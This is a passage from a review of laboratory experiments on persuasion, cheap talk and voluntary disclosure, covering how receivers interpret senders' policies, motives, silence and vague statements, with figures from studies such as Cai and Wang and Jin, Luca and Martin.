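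Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, left the calculation to the receiver but gave senders only three choices. The urn held three red balls and seven blue ones. The sender wanted the receiver to guess red and could use a perfect detector, no detector, or a noisy one that always reported red balls correctly but also reported blue balls as "red" a fifth of the time. After a "red" report from the noisy detector, the posterior probability that the ball was red was 0.68, and receivers guessed red 86 percent of the time. When the report left no doubt about the color, they guessed correctly at least 96 percent of the time.

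In a second treatment, a rival who wanted a guess of blue saw the first sender's detector and report and then chose his own detector. His noisy detector erred in the opposite direction, reporting "blue" for a fifth of the red balls. If the first noisy detector reports "red" and the second reports "blue", the two reports cancel out and the posterior returns to 0.3, so the receiver should guess blue. Receivers did so 77 percent of the time, but only 69 percent in the last ten rounds. Competition raised the share of correct guesses from 86 to 93 percent. Most of the extra information came from the rival's reports, because the first sender became only slightly more open.

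These success rates are weaker evidence of sophistication than they look. In the treatment with one sender, a credulous receiver would have made the right guess every time a detector sent a report, so those guesses, like the judges' identical verdicts, cannot distinguish credulity from sophistication. Nguyen's receivers could also often succeed by relying on the envelope's color. The urn experiment is more informative because its senders often chose policies under which "red" was poor evidence for red.

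### Ignoring the policy or miscalculating

A receiver who ignores the announced policy can make the same wrong guess as one who uses it but miscalculates. Holding the message fixed and varying the policy can separate the two. In the two-message version, receivers who got the message "red" guessed red 62 percent of the time when the policy implied a posterior of at least one half, and 21 percent when it implied a lower one. People who ignored the policy would guess red equally often in both cases, so the 41-point difference must come from guesses that took the policy into account.

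The same figures limit how common each kind of neglect can be. A credulous receiver always guesses red after "red", so credulity can account for at most 21 percent of guesses. A fully cursed receiver stays at her prior of 1/3 and always guesses blue, so full cursedness can account for at most 38 percent. This assumes a similar mix of receivers in both cases, which is reasonable because the computer matched people at random. The word itself did have some effect. At posteriors of at least one half, only 38 percent of guesses were red when the message was "blue", a lower share than when it was "red". Some of that difference could reflect stronger evidence behind the "red" messages, but Fréchette and colleagues found a small effect of the word in their main data after controlling for the posterior.

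The individual thresholds are weaker evidence that people used the policy, because people who ignored it can also fit a threshold. A receiver who always guesses blue fits a very high one. If senders use words in their ordinary sense, "red" never lowers the posterior below 1/3 and "blue" never raises it above 1/3, so a receiver who goes by the word alone fits a threshold of 1/3 and looks like someone who used the policy but was too easily persuaded. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which reanalyzes older experiments on belief updating, also urges caution about using choices between two options to infer how many people hold Bayesian beliefs.

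Faulty arithmetic probably explains much of the remaining error. By the last ten rounds, Wu and Ye's receivers made almost no mistakes on conclusive reports, but their success with the noisy "red" slipped from 86 to 83 percent. Experience removed only the errors that did not involve calculation. An experiment by Au and Li (2018) suggests that faulty arithmetic is not the only cause. As Fréchette and colleagues describe it, senders chose the posterior directly, so receivers had nothing to calculate, yet they still responded less than theory predicts. According to Wu and Ye, Au and Li explain that receivers disregard a sender's advice to punish him for revealing too little. Receivers who do this understand the policy but are willing to give up some of their expected payoff to reject it.

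### The best policy against real receivers

In both Nguyen's experiment and Au and Li's, receivers left indifferent at a posterior of 0.5 did what the sender wanted only about half the time. Either choice is equally good for them, but the textbook policy relies on their siding with the sender. In Nguyen's game, that policy is to put both red cards and two of the blue ones in red envelopes. The receiver then sees a red envelope 80 percent of the time and guesses red in half of those cases, so the sender succeeds 40 percent of the time, no more often than with complete honesty. If he puts only one blue card in a red envelope, the posterior rises to 2/3 and he can succeed 60 percent of the time. By the end of the 80 rounds, about 70 percent of senders had settled on this more honest policy.

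Fréchette and colleagues estimated how a typical receiver responds to each posterior and calculated which policy would earn a sender the most. The best policy has an informativeness of 0.60 when the sender can lie and 0.75 when he cannot, compared with 0.50 in theory. He should reveal about 63 percent of blue balls in the first case and 79 percent in the second, instead of half, which brings the posterior after his persuasive message to about 0.57 and 0.71 respectively. Concealing everything is still his worst choice, and full honesty is still worse than partial concealment. Receivers' skepticism therefore gives senders a reason to be more honest, as it did for the prosecutor facing a half-cursed judge. But it accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two kinds of sender, and it cannot explain why some senders who could lie revealed nothing.

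Senders did respond when the experimenters made receivers harder to persuade. In another treatment, a correct guess of red paid only 67 cents while a correct guess of blue still paid $2, so a receiver needed a posterior of 3/4 before guessing red. The difference between average posteriors rose from 0.30 to 0.42, although theory predicted 0.63.

Receivers' mistakes can also weaken a sender's incentive to be precise. Wu and Ye's theory predicts that a sender with a rival will always use the perfect detector, but only 39 percent did in the last ten rounds. Rivals often failed to choose the best reply and receivers did not always heed them, so the first sender earned as much with the noisy detector as with the perfect one.

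A skeptical receiver is also open to a tactic that would fail against a Bayesian. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) proves that a sender can gain by spreading his evidence over several steps when the receiver's belief moves only part of the way to the correct posterior. For example, the half-cursed judge starts with a 0.3 belief that the defendant is guilty, and conclusive proof of innocence lowers it only to 0.15. The prosecutor then orders a second test that flags every guilty defendant and 3 percent of innocent ones. If the test flags the defendant, her belief rises to 0.5, and she convicts someone whom the first test had cleared. A Bayesian judge would have stayed at zero. The prosecutor has to know her bias to do this, but *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies a sender who learns it while he is persuading.

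### Policies that nobody publishes

The receivers in these experiments knew the prior, everyone's payoffs, the policy in exact percentages and the chance that it applied. Most of them adjusted in the right direction, and they gave little weight to announcements that were not binding. People who are misled outside the laboratory therefore probably have some ability to reason from a policy. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether people would work out a policy they had not been shown.

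An announcement can also cover only part of what a sender does. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who publicly commits to one test, then privately runs others and reports only the results he likes. If the receiver is unsure enough how many more tests he can run, and such selection would benefit him, he cannot do as well as a sender who is fully bound by his announcement. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender announces nothing and gathers all his evidence in private, yet under general conditions he can do as well as if he had committed. Both results assume that the receiver reasons correctly about tests she never sees, which is harder than reading percentages off a screen. Being told what share of senders lie, or seeing a chatbot's instructions, would help her, but she would still have to work out how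 often each message occurs in each state.

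## Experiments in which only the sender's motive is known

A shopper rarely sees how often a salesman praises bad products, but she often knows that he earns a commission. To correct for his praise, she has to infer from this motive what he would say about a good product and about a bad one. The motive doesn't fully determine what he would say, because salesmen on the same commission may differ in how much they mind lying.

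### Advice from someone who earns a bonus

The best evidence that people can make this inference comes from Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*. They model a listener who assumes that the speaker cares about a weighted mix of two rewards:

R = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S.

Here R_L is the listener's gain from the action she takes, R_S is the speaker's gain from it, and λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. The speaker considers how a trusting listener would respond to each possible message. He is more likely to send a message if he expects a higher R from it, though he sometimes picks a worse one. His probabilities of sending each message form a signaling policy, which the listener puts into Bayes' rule.

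Suppose she is choosing between two credit cards. One is worth 1 to her and the other nothing, and she has no idea which is which. An adviser who weighs her interests and his own equally (λ = 0.5) recommends the first card. If he earns no bonus and is fairly consistent, he recommends the better card 88 percent of the time, so she should put the probability that he is right at 0.88. Now suppose he gets a bonus, also worth 1, if she takes the first card. He recommends it 98 percent of the time when it is the better card and 50 percent of the time when it is the worse one, since the bonus then exactly offsets his concern for her. Her belief should therefore be only 0.66. If the adviser is devoted to her (λ = 0.9), the same bonus lowers her belief only from 0.97 to 0.96. (These figures assume that the odds of his choosing one message over another grow by a factor of e⁴ for each unit of R.)

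Oktar and colleagues tested the model on 626 American adults, who imagined receiving advice about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants considered all 16 combinations and rated how strongly they agreed that the recommended card was much better for them than others. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was, and the researchers used these ratings as inputs to the model. Participants trusted advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. Across the 16 combinations, the model's predictions correlated with the average agreement ratings at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for prescriptions.

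A much cruder rule subtracts the size of the adviser's bonus from his perceived benevolence. Both this rule and the Bayesian model explained about 32 percent of the variation in individual ratings, and the rule scored better on a measure that penalizes the model for its three fitted parameters. The Bayesian model was better only at predicting how the effect of a bonus changed from one adviser to another.

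The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 participants, in which the adviser's gain was also good news for the listener. For example, the two now split the referral bonus equally. Participants trusted the advice more as the bonus rose, whereas a simple rule of marking advice down for every dollar the adviser earns predicts that they would trust it less. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the simple rule's correlations were negative. People evidently consider what a motive implies rather than just penalizing anyone who has one. However, the experimenters had explained why the two sides' interests coincided and excluded 83 people who did not understand this, so the result does not show that people would spot a shared interest unaided.

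These high correlations are less informative about individuals, because about 200 people rated each scenario in the first experiment and their personal errors largely cancel out in an average. The model's correlation with a single participant's ratings averaged 0.60 in the first experiment and 0.41 in the second, and it was not positive for 15 and 22 percent of participants, respectively.

They also do not show that people discount by the right amount. A correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it could be just as high if everyone discounted half as much as they should. The researchers also fitted the three parameters, including how erratic speakers are, to the participants' answers. Because the cards and advisers were imaginary, nobody can say how often a stranger with a $100 bonus would really recommend a bad card. Participants received $1.60 whatever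 they answered, so they had no financial incentive to judge accurately.

Real senders may also respond to a motive in ways a receiver would not expect. Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, matched senders with receivers whose political party was either right or wrong about a factual question. Paying some senders for being rated truthful made them less truthful, because they sent false messages that suited their receivers' politics. A receiver who knew only that a sender wanted to be rated truthful would probably have trusted him more, when she should have trusted him less.

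### Guessing how many senders lie

Testing whether people discount by the right amount requires real senders and real money. In *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026) gave 200 senders an envelope each. Half the envelopes contained $5 and half were empty, and senders earned $3 if the receiver opened their envelope. Full envelopes automatically carried a label saying that they contained $5. Senders with empty envelopes could use the same label or admit that the envelope was empty, and 57 percent of them lied. An envelope labeled as full was therefore full with probability 1/(1 + 0.57), or 0.64.

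Receivers knew everything except the lying rate. Each named the lowest price at which she would sell an envelope labeled as full. The computer then made a random offer between $0 and $5, and she sold if the offer was at least her price. Next she priced a lottery ticket with a 0.64 chance of winning $5, which was the same gamble as the envelope. A gap between her two prices should therefore reveal a mistake about the senders, whatever her attitude to risk.

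On average, receivers priced the envelope and the lottery almost equally, at $3.16 and $3.13, and their guesses of the lying rate averaged 55.7 percent. That average makes receivers look better at guessing than they were, because 181 of the 365 had been told the true rate earlier in the experiment. But the prices of receivers who got no help were just as close, at about $3.24 and $3.26.

Individual receivers did much worse. For those without help, the two prices differed by $0.77 on average. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If 27 percent of receivers were credulous and valued the envelope at $5, and 73 percent were fully cursed and valued it at $2.50, every receiver would be wrong, but the average would equal the envelope's true expected value of $3.18.

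Knapp and Stelzeneder tried to reduce these errors. They told one group of receivers the true lying rate and gave another a slider that converted any guess about the lying rate into the probability that the envelope was full, so receivers didn't have to do the Bayesian calculation themselves. A third group got both. The average error fell by $0.18, $0.12 and $0.16 respectively, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

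Much of the error probably had nothing to do with the senders. Receivers who got both aids knew the odds as exactly as they did for the lottery, yet their two prices still differed by about $0.60. People seem to struggle to price the same gamble consistently, and Knapp and Stelzeneder acknowledge that this noise inflates their measure of error. Wrong guesses about the lying rate also had a limited effect. A receiver who guessed 35 percent should have put the probability of a full envelope at 0.74, and one who guessed 76 percent should have put it at 0.57, so either would have misjudged the envelope's expected value by only 35 to 50 cents.

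The losses were even smaller, about 14 cents for receivers without help. A wrong price hurts a receiver only if the random offer falls between that price and the one she should have named, so an error of e dollars costs her e²/10 dollars on average, or 10 cents for an error of $1.

Information about senders may still be useful, since Knapp and Stelzeneder calculate that they had at most a 37 percent chance of detecting effects of the size they estimated. The first task may also have affected the second. Over a third of receivers named identical prices in both, perhaps to be consistent, and those who had learned the true lying rate put a lower price on the lottery as well as on the envelope. Among receivers who correctly answered all three questions on a short test of reflective thinking, the two aids together cut the average error of $0.94 by $0.55. The other receivers did not benefit. These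 subgroup comparisons were exploratory and need to be repeated before anyone relies on them.

### Trust in cheap talk

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) let senders choose how much to exaggerate, whereas a sender in the envelope experiment could tell only one lie. The sender learned a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most if this choice matched the secret number, while the sender earned most if it was higher than the secret number by an amount d, which both of them knew.

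When d is 4, standard theory predicts that messages carry no information, so a receiver should ignore them and choose 5. As d rose from 0.5 to 4, the correlation between the secret number and the message fell from 0.92 to 0.39, and the correlation between the message and the receiver's choice fell from 0.97 to 0.54. Senders and receivers both responded to the conflict of interest in the predicted direction, but at d = 4 both correlations should have been zero. Economists call this overcommunication because senders reveal more and receivers rely on messages more than equilibrium predicts.

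Other experiments show the same pattern. *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) used the numbers 1 to 5 and found correlations of 0.34 and 0.58 where theory again predicts zero. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports the same pattern when senders write messages in their own words, though senders gain more than receivers from this freedom.

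Since senders were more truthful than equilibrium predicts, some trust was justified. The table shows how Cai and Wang's receivers responded to each message in the 580 rounds with d = 4. The last column gives the choice that would have earned a receiver the most, given what senders actually did.

| Message | Times sent | Average secret number | Receivers' average choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
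| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6 |

Receivers discounted high messages heavily but were still somewhat too trusting. When they heard 9, they chose 6.6 on average, while the best choice was 6.

At first sight, this trust reduced receivers' earnings. Cai and Wang calculate that in the longest session a receiver would have earned 58 points per round by taking every message literally, 72 by ignoring every message, and 77 by always making the best choice. Real receivers earned about 66, less than if they had ignored the messages.

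Receivers lost points because their choices varied so widely around the average choice in the table, not because their average level of trust was wrong. Based on the frequencies that Cai and Wang report, a receiver who always made that average choice, rounded to a whole number, would have earned about 75 points per round over the 580 rounds, compared with 72 for ignoring every message. The variation lowered real receivers' scores because the payoff formula deducts more for one large miss than for two misses half its size.

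Some of the variation came from differences between people. Of the 32 receivers in the longest session, Cai and Wang classify three as literal believers. Another three adjusted their choices as if every sender exaggerated by exactly 4 whenever he could. Eleven mostly ignored the messages, nine came close to the best choices, and six fitted no pattern. The classification is rough, because it allows for errors and some receivers fitted more than one type, but it suggests that people who knew the same motive assumed very different policies. Believing the messages literally earned 14 points per round less than ignoring them, and subtracting a fixed exaggeration earned no more than ignoring them.

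In other versions of the game, trusting senders did not lower receivers' overall earnings. In two further sessions that Cai and Wang ran with milder penalties for wrong choices, receivers facing the same conflict of interest earned slightly more than the equilibrium prediction. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, receivers earned 80.6 points per round at the largest conflict of interest, compared with a prediction of 80.8. Receivers in these experiments earned about as much as someone who ignored every message would have, though they could have earned more by judging senders more accurately.

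In one of the milder sessions, senders had a one-in-ten chance of seeing a randomly drawn number instead of the true one. If receivers trusted senders out of deference to experts, that chance of error should have made them more wary, but Cai and Wang saw no clear effect.

It is less clear why senders reveal so much. Wang and colleagues tracked senders' eyes and found that they looked at the payoffs for the true number about five times as long as at those for any other number. Senders who concentrate on the truth may not fully imagine the position of someone who doesn't know it. Their pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect either guilt or mental effort. A receiver who knows only how a sender is paid cannot see how these factors affect the sender's messages. When the conflict of interest was largest, receivers guessed the wrong number 78 percent of the time,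 while the researchers, using both the messages and the eye-tracking data, were wrong 38 percent of the time. Always choosing the middle number would be wrong 80 percent of the time, so receivers learned little about the exact number from messages and motives alone.

### When weak support backfires

Receivers can also correct too much. Suppose a product has five test scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and a buyer wants to know their average. The seller shows her one score, a 6. If he picked it at random, she should expect the average to be 5.2, slightly higher than the 5 she expected before. If he picked his best score, the other four lie between 0 and 6, so she should expect those to average 3 and all five to average 3.6. The 6 should then lower her estimate, even though it is above 5. When the seller shows his best score, it should raise her estimate only if it is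 above 8.3.

A weak argument for a claim can leave people believing it less than if they had heard no argument, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011), in *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, found that people who read one weak reason to expect an outcome judged it less likely than people who read none. They suggested that people focus on the reason given and neglect other possible causes. If so, the effect is a mistake in reasoning and does not require a sender with a motive.

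Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, traced the effect, in which weak evidence for a claim lowers belief in it, to people's beliefs about persuaders. In their experiment, a contestant revealed sticks one at a time to convince a judge that the sticks in a set were long, or short, on average. Weakly favorable sticks backfired only among participants who expected a contestant to show his strongest evidence first.

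Discounting a sender's evidence is correct if senders lead with their best evidence, but it is an overcorrection when the sender had little to choose from. For example, if a product had only one test score, a 6, a buyer who inferred that the seller was hiding worse scores would discount the 6 too much. To judge what a 6 means, she needs to know how many scores the seller had, and knowing that he wants a sale does not tell her that.

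### Messages against the sender's interest

A salesman who admits that a product is bad loses a sale, so his admission deserves more belief than his praise. *Strategic Communication and the Underuse of Incentive-Based Credibility* (Feess, Jost and Ressi, 2023) tests whether people give more weight to messages that go against the sender's interest. Participants answered questions such as whether unemployment in a given American state was lower under the Obama or the Trump administration. They then received a message from a sender who knew the answer. Some senders earned a bonus if the receiver answered "Trump" and others if she answered "Obama", and each receiver knew which answer her sender wanted.

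When telling the truth helped them earn a bonus, 95 or 96 percent of senders did so, but when it didn't, 52 to 63 percent lied. As a result, messages that served the sender's interest were true 62 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 89 or 90 percent for messages against it.

A receiver who already has an opinion should weigh the message against it. Suppose a sender wants the receiver to answer "Trump", and says "Trump" 95 percent of the time when that is correct and 52 percent of the time when it is not. A receiver who had answered "Obama" and hears "Trump" should switch only if she was less than 65 percent sure of her answer. A receiver who had answered "Trump" and hears "Obama" should switch unless she was more than 90 percent sure.

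In their first study, Feess and colleagues found that receivers were more likely to disregard a true message than to follow a false one. These receivers were not necessarily too skeptical, because a receiver who is 70 percent sure of her answer is right to ignore a self-serving message, even if it turns out to be true. The researchers therefore designed a larger study that compares each receiver's choice with the best choice given her confidence and the senders' record.

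The new study also examines why receivers disregard true messages. Some of its 1,200 planned participants estimate how often senders lie. Others learn the actual lying rates and must do the Bayesian calculation themselves. A third group learns how often each kind of message is true, and a fourth first imagines what they would say as the sender. Feess and colleagues had completed the study by July 2026, but its registry entry contains no results. That month, they registered a further treatment (Feess and colleagues, 2026) in which receivers learn how often each kind of message is true, answer a comprehension question, and explain their choices, partly to help understand any underreaction that remains.

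Cursed receivers would make this error, because they give an admission too little weight. Other evidence suggests that people do not always make it. In Cai and Wang's game, the sender always wanted a higher choice, so a low message went against his interest. Receivers who heard "1" chose 2.8 on average, almost exactly the average secret number when senders sent that message, though they sent it only 31 times. Unlike people answering questions about Obama and Trump, those receivers had no opinion of their own to defend.

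*Can Leaders Persuade?* describes an experiment in which people heard speeches for and against immigration by both Obama and Trump, with an actor's recordings of the same speeches for comparison. With the wording held fixed, the leaders persuaded people when listeners had not expected their message. However, an unexpected message does not necessarily go against the speaker's interest. The experiment also measured changes in belief about immigration, so it cannot show whether listeners gave the speeches as much weight as they deserved.

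## Drawing conclusions from silence and vague statements

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed that a seller who is not allowed to lie gains nothing by staying silent if buyers reason well enough about his silence. Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost, and he earns more the higher buyers estimate it to be.

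If no seller disclosed, buyers would estimate 3, so a seller with a 5 would do better to prove it. If only the 5s disclose, the silent sellers have anything from 1 to 4, which averages 2.5, so the 4s do better to disclose too. The average among silent sellers then falls to 2, so the 3s disclose, and then to 1.5, so the 2s disclose. Only the 1s stay silent, and buyers who hear nothing conclude that the quality is 1.

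This is the unraveling argument from the prosecutor example, with five states instead of two. If it worked in practice, a government that banned false claims would not also have to require disclosure. But it depends on buyers being skeptical. If every buyer still estimated 3 after silence, sellers with 1s and 2s would stay silent, and buyers would overestimate those products by 1.5 on average. It also depends on sellers following the reasoning through. When some sellers with 2s and 3s stay silent, a buyer who reads silence as 1 is too pessimistic, and her empirical best response is to estimate the true average among silent sellers.

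### Guesses after a blank message

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory game with 324 people. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it or skipped, but could not report a false number. The receiver saw the reported number or a blank space and then guessed the secret number, in steps of one half. The receiver earned more the closer the guess was to the secret number, and the sender earned more the higher the guess. The instructions made clear that a blank meant the sender had chosen not to report.

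In two versions of the game, subjects got no feedback after each round. In one, they kept the same role throughout, and in the other, they switched roles at random. In a third version, they also switched roles, but learned the secret number and the receiver's guess after every round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
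| Disclosure of a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Disclosure of a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Disclosure of a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Disclosure of a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Receivers treated silence as bad news, since they guessed well below 3. But without feedback, they guessed about half a point too high. A cursed receiver with χ = 0.4 would make the same average guess, because 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.73 = 2.24. When Jin and colleagues used numbers from 1 to 10, receivers still guessed too high after silence, averaging 3.4 when the true average was 2.6. Higher stakes made little difference. Receivers lost 10.5 percent of the payoff they could have expected at ordinary stakes, and 9.3 percent when a single decision paid ten times as much.

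After the 45 rounds, the researchers asked receivers how often senders had disclosed each number. Receivers knew that hardly anyone disclosed a 1. But in the versions without feedback, they thought only 27 or 28 percent of senders with a 2 had disclosed it, when 42 or 43 percent had. They also underestimated how often senders disclosed a 3. So they overestimated the chance that a blank meant a 2 or a 3, and those with more optimistic beliefs guessed higher numbers.

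### Were senders right to withhold?

A sender with a 1 had nothing to lose by keeping quiet. In theory, a sender with a 2 should have disclosed it, but without feedback the average guess after silence was above 2, so he did better by hiding it. More than half of senders with a 2 did so. Senders also had a good idea of what to expect. In the two versions without feedback, their estimates of the average guess after silence were 2.27 and 2.14, and the true figures were 2.24 and 2.28. Roughly one in five senders with a 3 hid it, which was a mistake because the average guess after silence was below 3.

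With feedback, senders eventually stopped gaining from hiding a 2. In the first 15 rounds, receivers guessed an average of 2.19 after silence, while the true average was 1.90. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50 and the true average was 1.46. In the last five rounds, two-thirds of senders with a 2 and all senders with a 3 disclosed their number, which is close to full unraveling. In the versions without feedback, receivers still guessed 0.4 to 0.6 too high in the last 15 rounds, and switching roles had not helped them.

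Receivers seem to have learned from feedback what to guess, but not the senders' policy. At the end, those who had been given feedback still believed that senders had disclosed only 32 percent of 2s, when the true figure was 50 percent. They had probably just noticed that their guesses after a blank were usually too high. Jin and colleagues found that receivers who learned they had guessed too high after one blank tended to guess lower after the next.

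Showing receivers the senders' policy helped much less. After round 45, the researchers told everyone in the two versions with changing roles how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. Receivers could have used these counts to calculate the average hidden number exactly. Subjects then played five more rounds. Those who had never had feedback guessed an average of 2.13 after silence in the five rounds before they saw the counts and 2.17 in the five rounds after, when the true average was about 1.6. The first version of the paper (Jin, Luca and Martin 2015) reported that disclosure rates improved receivers' inferences, but the 2018 revision found no significant change. The comparison uses only about 100 blanks before and 100 after, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, receivers in the urn experiment of Fréchette and colleagues clearly responded to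 a policy they could see. That policy covered two colors, whereas these counts covered five numbers, and receivers had to work out for themselves what the counts implied.

### Advice, a realistic setting and a second number

Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested whether conversation or a familiar setting would make people more skeptical. Their 303 subjects at the University of Nottingham played a similar game for 30 rounds without feedback, with two receivers for every sender. In one treatment, the two receivers could chat for a minute before guessing. In another, the sender played a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a food hygiene rating, which restaurants in England don't have to do.

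Neither chat nor the restaurant setting had a significant effect on guesses. After silence, receivers guessed 2.26 in the basic game, 2.23 with chat and 2.19 in the restaurant setting, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.96, 1.96 and 1.82. Chat may have made little difference because only 70 of the 2,302 messages offered a reason why a sender might hide his number. Pairs who exchanged more messages of this kind guessed lower. Senders in the restaurant setting predicted lower guesses than senders in the basic game did, but they disclosed no more often.

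Montero and Sheth also asked receivers every five rounds how often senders disclosed each number, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the guess that these beliefs implied. In the basic game the implied guess was 2.19. Wrong beliefs about senders therefore account for about three-quarters of the gap between the true average of 1.96 and the actual guess of 2.26. The rest arises because receivers did not draw the full conclusion from their beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which giving receivers the correct disclosure rates barely changed their guesses. Receivers may form an impression of what silence means first, and report disclosure rates that fit it when asked.

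Senders in Nottingham were also worse at the game. They disclosed a 3 only 63 to 69 percent of the time, although receivers guessed about 2.2 when senders stayed silent. Incomplete disclosure alone therefore does not prove that senders are profiting from naive receivers.

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tried to make the logic of silence easier to see. Half of their 120 subjects at the University of Maryland played the usual game with one number. The other half played a version in which the sender had two independent numbers and could disclose both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each. A receiver who sees a 4 and a missing number should find it easier to ask why the sender chose to show her the 4. People often reason better about several possibilities when the presentation draws attention to each one.

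The second number changed senders' behavior but not receivers'. The disclosure rate for 1s and 2s rose from 16.5 to 33.4 percent, while the rate for higher numbers stayed about the same. Receivers' guesses after silence remained close to 3 in both games. If all five numbers are equally likely, the disclosure rates imply that undisclosed numbers averaged just under 1.9 in both. When Farina and Leccese asked about beliefs, senders with two numbers expected more skepticism from receivers than senders with one number did, but receivers' beliefs had not changed. Senders disclosed bad numbers to avoid a suspicion that receivers did not have, and a sender with a 2 would have done better by not disclosing it.

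### Why silence is harder to read than speech

When a sender reports a verified 3, the receiver only has to believe him, and Jin and colleagues' receivers did. Silence has no literal content, so its meaning comes entirely from the sender's policy. A receiver who doesn't think about that policy has only her prior to go on. Credulous and fully cursed receivers therefore both mistakenly keep their prior after silence, even though they make opposite errors after a salesman's praise.

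When facts are verifiable, a receiver can believe good news completely and still react too little to its absence. Her beliefs are then too favorable on average, and a sender who knows the facts can exploit this by choosing when to disclose them.

To interpret silence correctly, receivers must also consider what the sender would have done with each number he might have had. If senders expect receivers to guess 3 after silence, they disclose 4s and 5s, so the undisclosed numbers are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. Receivers who guess about 2.2 have reasoned roughly this far. To get to 1, they would have to realize that senders with a 3, and then those with a 2, would also want to disclose. Jin and colleagues found that many people who played skillfully as senders were naive as receivers.

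These results also bear on the dispute over whether people stop being cursed once they have seen a message. Receivers saw the blank before they guessed, so Cohen and Li's model suggests that they should have interpreted it correctly. The model of Fong and colleagues, in which people underreact even to what they have observed, fits these results better. A blank, although visible, may not prompt people to ask why the sender left it, as they would ask about a vote or a price.

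Outside the laboratory, a receiver has to notice that information is missing without a prompt such as an empty box on the screen. Silence can also be innocent, because the sender may not know the fact or may think it unimportant. King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) ran experiments in which the sender might be uninformed, and silence was more common when senders were more likely to be uninformed. Under those conditions, some trust in silent senders is justified, and a receiver who assumed the worst would be overcorrecting.

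### Vague statements

A college ranked tenth can truthfully call itself a top-ten college, but a reader who pictures a typical member of the top ten will think of a rank around fifth or sixth. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, studied such statements with 158 subjects in Munich. Each sender had a secret number from 0 to 5. In one treatment, the sender could name any range that included the number. In the other, the sender had to give the exact number or say nothing.

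A skeptical receiver takes a range to mean its lowest number, because a sender with a higher number would have named a higher range. Deversi and colleagues use a model in which naive receivers guess the midpoint instead. The sender's best message is then a range from the true number up to 5. If a sender with a 2 says "2 to 5", a naive receiver guesses 3.5 and a sophisticated one guesses 2. From the sixth round on, the most common message from senders with a 2, 3 or 4 was the range the model predicts, though senders with a 1 more often kept quiet.

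Receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom and the middle of the range. Deversi and colleagues classify 57 percent of receivers as sophisticated because they guessed the midpoint in fewer than 15 percent of the rounds where they saw no exact number. The rest were naive to varying degrees. An average guess that looks like moderate cursedness can therefore come from a mix of receivers who interpret vague messages almost correctly and receivers who often ignore why the sender was vague.

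Subjects got feedback after each round and improved. When senders could use ranges, the average guess fell from 32 percent of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19 percent in the last five. When senders could not use ranges, the average guess after silence fell from 38 to 27 percent of the way up the scale. Receivers still overestimated senders' numbers at the end.

A drawback of banning vagueness is that some senders who would have named a range say nothing instead. The disclosure rate was 75 percent when senders could give ranges and 51.5 percent when they could not. In the model, the ban hurts sophisticated receivers because they can work out the exact number from a range but not always from silence. Naive receivers gain more than sophisticated ones lose. If half of receivers are naive, the ban lowers the average squared error from 1.15 to 0.75.

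The experiment gives this prediction moderate support. Exact disclosure reduced naive receivers' average error by a quarter of a point, and the change for sophisticated receivers was not statistically significant. Across all rounds, the overall improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It became significant when the researchers included only senders who behaved as the model predicts, a restriction they chose after seeing the data. They argue that professional marketers resemble those senders. Some organizations already require exact disclosure. Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main consumer-testing body, does not let companies advertise a grade like "very good" without the exact mark.

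### When the skeptical conclusion hurts

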